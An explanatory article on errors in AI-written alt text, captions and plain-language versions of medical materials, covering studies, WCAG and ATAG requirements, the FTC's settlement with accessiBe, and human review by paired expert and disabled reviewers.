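Leonardi and colleagues compared alt text written by GPT-4o with the existing text on five shopping websites. Across 494 comparisons, sixteen students rated the AI version higher in 44.5% of cases, the same in 36.6% and lower in 18.8%. The AI text was better on average, but by these ratings, a shop that automatically replaced all its alt text would make nearly one description in five worse.

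Scientific images seem to be harder for models to describe. *Human vs LLM-Generated Alt Text for STEM Image Accessibility* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote fluent descriptions of them but often missed structural details that a blind reader needs. In the study, two common automatic scores, BLEU and METEOR, caught only some of the errors that mattered, as they mainly measure how closely the wording matches a reference description. For example, the second and third descriptions of the dosing chart differ by a single number, so they would get nearly the same score.

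Errors can build up when one model works from another's output. Elavsky and Bearfield had a model describe a bar chart, then had a new session draw a chart from that description, and repeated both steps. The original bars showed 5.3, 4.1, 3.8, 0.34 and "more than 19". At the end of one chain with Claude Sonnet 4, the values were 5.5, 4.5, 4, 0.5 and 19. When the researchers asked Claude and ChatGPT for a description for a blind person, both left out important information and invented the name of a data source, the "Economic Policy Foundation".

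This was a demonstration with one chart and two older models, so it can't show how often such errors occur. It does suggest that the hospital should write the alt text from the doses in the guideline, then compare it with the finished chart. A model working only from the picture has to estimate numbers that the hospital already has.

### How blind readers check descriptions

Blind people who use AI have developed ways to check it. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people about tools that describe what is in front of a phone's camera. One participant scans a can's barcode first, then checks whether the AI gives the same contents. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. A third calls a human volunteer instead if an AI tool is "acting weird" with money or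 documents.

The barcode is the best of these checks because it doesn't depend on the AI's reading of the picture. Repeated photographs can expose an error caused by glare or a bad angle, but a model that makes the same mistake each time will seem reliable. Neither method helps much with a chart on a hospital's website. The patient could run the image through another AI tool, but that tool might make the same mistakes.

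Some participants blamed themselves when the AI failed. "It's garbage in, garbage out", said one, who thought that poor lighting or the wrong distance stopped the tool from recognising things. This belief is hard to correct because it is sometimes true. Blind users often can't check whether a photograph was clear enough, as a sighted user could, so they may blame themselves for the software's errors. People who think an error was their fault are also less likely to report it, so a developer who counts complaints will underestimate the problem.

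For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed a larger group of 19 blind or low-vision people. The participants found it easiest to check an answer when they already knew something about the subject. One caught an error in a measurement that way, though the software gave no warning. A patient reading the chart to learn the dose doesn't have that knowledge.

Dey and colleagues' participants preferred to ask a person about medical or financial matters. This precaution is sensible but requires them to know in advance which descriptions could be dangerous. Someone might treat a leaflet's picture as decoration and never learn that it contained a warning. The two interview studies shared researchers and recruited mainly through the same American organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

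### Showing readers where descriptions disagree

Software can make it easier to compare answers. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind or low-vision people and nine difficult images. For each image, the researchers ran three models three times each to get nine descriptions. Participants received one description, a list of all nine, or a combined version with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

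| Format | Claims flagged per image | Correct flags | False alarms | Rated reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version with summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

A flag counted as correct if the claim was false or couldn't be verified from the image. The table's two columns of counts leave out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments. Correct flags and false alarms both rose with the combined version, but correct flags rose faster, from 78% of the counted flags with one description to 88%. Participants therefore flagged more claims without becoming less accurate.

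The gain is still smaller than it looks, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one and so gave participants more to find. Chen and colleagues also didn't report how many errors went unnoticed, so we can't tell what share participants caught.

When people had several descriptions, they based 94% to 96% of their flags on disagreement between them. Disagreement helps only if the models make different mistakes. If all nine descriptions gave the same wrong dose, the summary would list that dose under "agreements" and make it more convincing. Disagreement can also cast doubt on a true claim. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it.

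People who had only one description relied on weaker clues. More than half of their flags were for missing detail. One person trusted a description of a chart because it didn't use words such as "perhaps", although errors were especially common in descriptions of that chart.

A hospital could use the same comparison before publication, when someone who can see the chart can settle each disagreement. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026) argue in *Beyond Alternative Text* that the institution that publishes a document should pay for its description and check it, instead of leaving the checking to blind readers. In their prototype, a large model prepares a detailed account of each figure, and a small model on the reader's laptop answers questions from it, so readers don't have to listen to every detail. But in early tests the small models gave some wrong or incomplete answers and sometimes ran out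 of time. The software's checks also couldn't detect a wrong number if every file contained it.

Another limit of letting readers ask questions is that they may not know what to ask. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, a study of 3D models by Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), ten blind or low-vision people listened to descriptions of objects, asked questions about them, and made copies in clay. They could form a general impression of an object but struggled to specify changes to it, partly because they didn't know about features they hadn't thought to ask about. Similarly, a patient who doesn't know that the chart has a separate row for kidney disease won't ask what is in it.

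### Captions

Captions can contain invented text too. Modern speech-recognition software often writes the most likely words for a recording, and it may add words nobody spoke during a pause or unclear speech. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of the transcriptions they tested from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, contained whole phrases or sentences that weren't in the recording. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or made false associations.

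The inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, particularly people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A hospital that films stroke patients talking about their recovery could therefore get worse captions for the patients than for their doctors.

If 1% of segments contained an invention and the errors were independent, a video with 60 segments would have a 45% chance of at least one. But the tests date from 2023 and included many speakers with aphasia, so that figure is a poor estimate for a clearly spoken video captioned with current software.

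Captions can score well on word error rate, the usual measure of their quality, and still contain dangerous errors. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a pharmacist says "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" in a 1,000-word video, and the caption leaves out "not". If everything else is right, the word error rate is 0.1%, but deaf patients read "Do take ibuprofen with this medicine", and following that advice could cause bleeding.

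A person who can hear the recording could correct this easily. Review removed most of the serious errors from the medical notes drafted by speech recognition. If the video has a script, software can also compare it with the captions and mark every difference. The reviewer still has to listen, because the speaker may have departed from the script. Live captions are riskier, since viewers read them before anyone can correct them.

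### Easy-read and plain-language versions

Simplifying a text means leaving things out, which can include warnings. Suppose a medicine leaflet contains this sentence: "If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember, unless it is almost time for the next dose." A model shortens it to "If you miss a dose, take it when you remember." The new sentence is easier to read, but a patient who remembers just before the next dose may take two doses close together.

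A readability score would reward this mistake. The Flesch score, which the researchers with the oral cancer leaflet used, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Removing the safety condition shortens the sentence from 21 words and 25 syllables to 10 words and 12 syllables, and raises its score from about 85 to about 95.

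A simplification can also make a warning too broad. If "Do not take ibuprofen or aspirin unless your doctor tells you to" becomes "Do not take painkillers", a patient may go without a safe painkiller or stop taking aspirin that their doctor prescribed. A reviewer who reads quickly could miss each of these changes, because the new sentence sounds like reasonable advice. The reviewer has to compare it with the original and check that every condition, exception and warning is still there.

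The pictures in an easy-read leaflet need the same check. If the text gives a dose of one tablet and the picture beside it shows two, someone who relies mainly on the picture could take a double dose.

### Who counts as the expert

A sighted pharmacist can tell whether the alt text matches the chart, but she is a poor judge of how well it works for someone who only hears it. Because she has seen the chart, she may not notice that the text gives the numbers in a confusing order. A blind person who uses a screen reader every day can judge that, but can't confirm that the numbers match the chart. Alt text therefore needs sign-off from both kinds of reviewer.

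| Content | Who checks the facts | Who judges whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | A sighted person who knows the subject and has the image and its source | A screen-reader user |
| Captions | A hearing person who knows the subject and has the recording | A deaf or hard-of-hearing viewer |
| Easy-read text | A specialist who compares it with the original | People with learning disabilities |

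The same person can sometimes do part of both jobs. A blind pharmacist could spot the wrong evening dose by comparing the alt text with the guideline, though someone else would have to confirm that the alt text matched the picture. The roles depend on what each person can check, and disabled reviewers can have expertise beyond accessibility.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers can judge whether captions stay up long enough to read, show clearly who is speaking, and include the important sounds. In its standards for easy-read text, Inclusion Europe, an association of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, tells publishers to involve people with intellectual disabilities in the work.

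The two reviewers can test the text together. The screen-reader user listens to only the alt text and answers a practical question, such as "How much should someone with severe kidney disease take in the evening?" The pharmacist then compares the answer with the chart. The first alt text would produce no answer, the second "5 mg", and the third the right dose. A deaf viewer could answer questions from the captions with the sound off, and a person with a learning disability could explain what they would do after missing a dose.

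The fact check has to come last so that it covers any detail added at the screen-reader user's request. It is more efficient to ask that user what the description needs before anyone writes it, and again when there is a draft.

The reason for pairing a pharmacist with a screen-reader user is that they know different things, and it isn't based on a trial that measured how many errors the pair catches. A hospital could measure this by planting wrong numbers in some alt texts and removing useful details from others. We expect the pharmacist would catch more of the wrong numbers and the screen-reader user would notice more of the missing details.

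### What the standards require

The main international standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its criterion 1.1.1 requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative that serves an equivalent purpose. Exceptions include purely decorative pictures, which screen readers should be able to skip. Leonardi and colleagues describe G94, the W3C's technique for short alternatives, under which the text must also present the same information as the image.

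Both faulty descriptions of the dosing chart fail that test, the first because it doesn't serve the chart's purpose and the second because it doesn't present the same information. WCAG doesn't prohibit AI-written alt text or require a particular person to approve it. A correct description can meet the criterion whoever wrote it, but somebody has to confirm that it is correct.

WCAG requires captions for most recorded video with sound, and the W3C considers automatic captions inadequate unless someone has confirmed that they are fully accurate. Easy-read versions get less protection, because WCAG's criterion on reading level belongs to its highest tier, AAA, which most accessibility laws don't require.

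Another W3C standard, the Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG 2.0) from 2015, covers software for making web pages. Under Guideline B.2.3, authors must be able to edit the alternatives for images and other media. If the software tries to supply missing alt text, it must not use generic words such as "image" or irrelevant ones such as a file name. It must also let the author accept, change or reject its suggestion before adding it to the page. If it makes the suggestion after the author has finished working, it must mark the suggestion the next time the author edits the page.

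This rule predates today's chatbots but fits AI-written alt text well. A program that silently fills in every missing description would break it. But the rule guarantees authors only the chance to review. If an author accepts 200 suggestions without reading them, the software still complies, but the descriptions may be wrong.

### The accessiBe case

Some companies have sold automation as a way to meet the standards without this work. AccessiBe claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. Fredrikson, an American law firm, quotes an advertisement that promised businesses compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year.

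In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported. According to the complaint, the plug-in sometimes failed to make basic parts of a website accessible, including headings, tables, images and recordings. The FTC also alleged that the company had presented articles and reviews as independent when it had connections to the reviewers.

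The FTC voted 3–0 to approve a settlement with accessiBe (National Law Review, *FTC Settles With accessiBe For Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance*, 2025). The final order requires the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant. The order lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*.

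The order is about advertising and doesn't ban the plug-in or automated accessibility tools in general. The case was settled, so no court ruled on how well the product worked. The order is still a useful warning to buyers. A hospital considering a tool that writes alt text should ask for results on charts like its own, including how many numbers were wrong and what blind readers could do with the descriptions. A report that every image has alt text doesn't show whether the text is accurate or useful.

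### Whether imperfect access is better than none

The best argument for publishing unreviewed AI descriptions is that the images would often have no description otherwise. Raees and colleagues cite audits in which about half of the figures in academic publications had no alt text or only uninformative text. A hospital may have thousands of old photographs and nobody with time to describe them. If an AI system can describe most of them correctly today, waiting for perfect descriptions also harms blind readers.

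*Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an article from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), agrees that a vague description can be better than nothing for someone browsing a website. But it calls "better than nothing" a "dangerously low bar" and warns that organisations may stop paying people to write good descriptions once every image has an automatic one. It recommends using AI to assist human writers, with labels on AI-written text, a way to report errors, and testing with blind users.

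Droutsas and colleagues cite research from 2021 which found that unsuitable alt text could be at least as much of a problem as missing alt text. One reason is that a patient whose screen reader announces an image without a description knows that something is missing and can phone the clinic, while a patient who hears a wrong dose has no reason to phone.

Whether publishing the descriptions does more good than harm depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. If 5% of them contain a serious error, publishing is beneficial on average only when the harm from a wrong description is less than 19 times the benefit of a right one (0.95/0.05 = 19). A false detail in the description of a waiting room photograph would almost certainly fall below that limit. A wrong dose of a blood thinner would exceed it, because the error could cause a fatal bleed, while a correct description mostly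 saves the patient a phone call.

Many blind people also now have apps that can describe an image without alt text, so the alternative to the hospital's description is no longer always nothing. They know that the app's description comes from AI. If the hospital publishes a similar description as ordinary alt text, readers may reasonably assume that the hospital has checked it, and could trust it more than they would have trusted their own app. But not everyone has such an app, and the hospital's description may be better because the hospital can give its model the whole leaflet as context.

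Telling readers that nobody has reviewed the text removes that false assurance. The notice has to be somewhere a screen reader will read it, such as at the start of the description. It is most useful if it also includes another way to get the information. A patient who hears "AI description, not checked" knows to be careful but still has only an unverified dose, so adding the pharmacy's phone number gives them a way to check it.

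| | Readers know the text is unreviewed | Readers don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, such as a photograph of the waiting room | Reasonable to publish while the hospital works through its backlog | Often better than silence, but readers may trust it too much |
| High stakes, such as the dosing chart | Not acceptable as the source of a dose, even with a warning | Not acceptable |

Until the pharmacist and a screen-reader user have approved the full alt text for the dosing chart, the hospital can use the placeholder "Dosing chart. Description not yet available. For your dose, phone the pharmacy", followed by the number. Someone has to answer that phone, and the full description should follow soon, because sighted patients can already read the chart. A photograph of the hospital garden can wait longer for its review.
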